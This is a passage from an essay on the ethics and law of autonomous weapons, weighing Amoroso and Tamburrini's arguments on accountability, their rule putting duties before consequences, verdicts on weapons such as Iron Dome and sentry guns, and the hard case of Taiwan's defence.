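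The gap is smaller than this suggests. Someone who programs a weapon to massacre people is plainly guilty, and so is a commander who knowingly uses one where it is likely to commit crimes. Many civilian deaths already go unpunished, because soldiers who kill civilians by honest mistake haven't normally committed a war crime. In the invented example, a court could still try the manufacturer for falsifying the tests. States could also make a named officer legally responsible for each deployment, although an officer who took every reasonable precaution might then go to prison for a software fault.

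Rebecca Crootof, a law professor who opposes a ban, has suggested relying more on the responsibility of states, which could pay for the harm their weapons do. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this wouldn't deter crimes as well as punishing individuals does, and they quote the Nuremberg judges, who held that men, "not abstract entities", commit international crimes. This is a good reason to keep punishing individuals who do wrong, but a weaker reason to forbid a weapon that causes fewer wrongful deaths, because most civilians would care more about surviving than about whether someone could be prosecuted for killing them.

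### Putting duties before consequences

Objections based on dignity and accountability carry little weight against weapons that kill nobody, such as a swarm that destroys empty radar stations, as do objections based on peace against a weapon that kills people without threatening stability. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a rule for combining the two kinds of argument. If an argument from duties or rights applies, its conclusion stands whatever the consequences. Otherwise, states should judge the weapon by its consequences, including its effects on peace.

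To apply the rule, they ask how much human control each weapon needs, using a scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Their verdicts on particular weapons are as follows:

| Weapon | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry gun on a border | A person should approve each attack | It shoots people, and there is time to ask |
| Brimstone missile in fire-and-forget mode | A person must judge the area beforehand and be able to call off the attack | The situation may change after launch |
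| Iron Dome | It may fire without a person | It targets rockets and doesn't threaten stability |
| Underwater drone that follows missile submarines | States can seek a ban | It kills nobody but could weaken nuclear deterrence |

The rule is useful because it does not treat all autonomous weapons alike. It would restrict the underwater drone, which a treaty on lethal weapons alone would not cover, but not Iron Dome. It can also take the setting into account. Amoroso and Tamburrini, for example, would have crews switch off the fully autonomous mode of a vehicle's protective system when civilians are nearby.

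The argument for the priority of duties rests on *jus cogens*, the small set of international rules from which no state may depart, and on the assumption that the basic principles of humanitarian law, human rights law and international criminal law belong to this set. Even if they do, it doesn't follow that they forbid a machine to select a human target. States agree that nobody may deliberately attack civilians, but they don't agree that an accurate machine violates a soldier's dignity. The priority rule can't settle that disagreement because it presupposes that the machine does.

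The defence of Taiwan is a hard case for Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule. A drone that hunts for landing craft kills the people aboard, so the rule would require someone with enough time to veto each attack. Chinese jamming could make that impossible. Taiwan would then have to give up this use of autonomous weapons, which may be the one most likely to prevent a war. The rule would forbid it even if d were negative and many more people would die in the invasion than the drones would kill.
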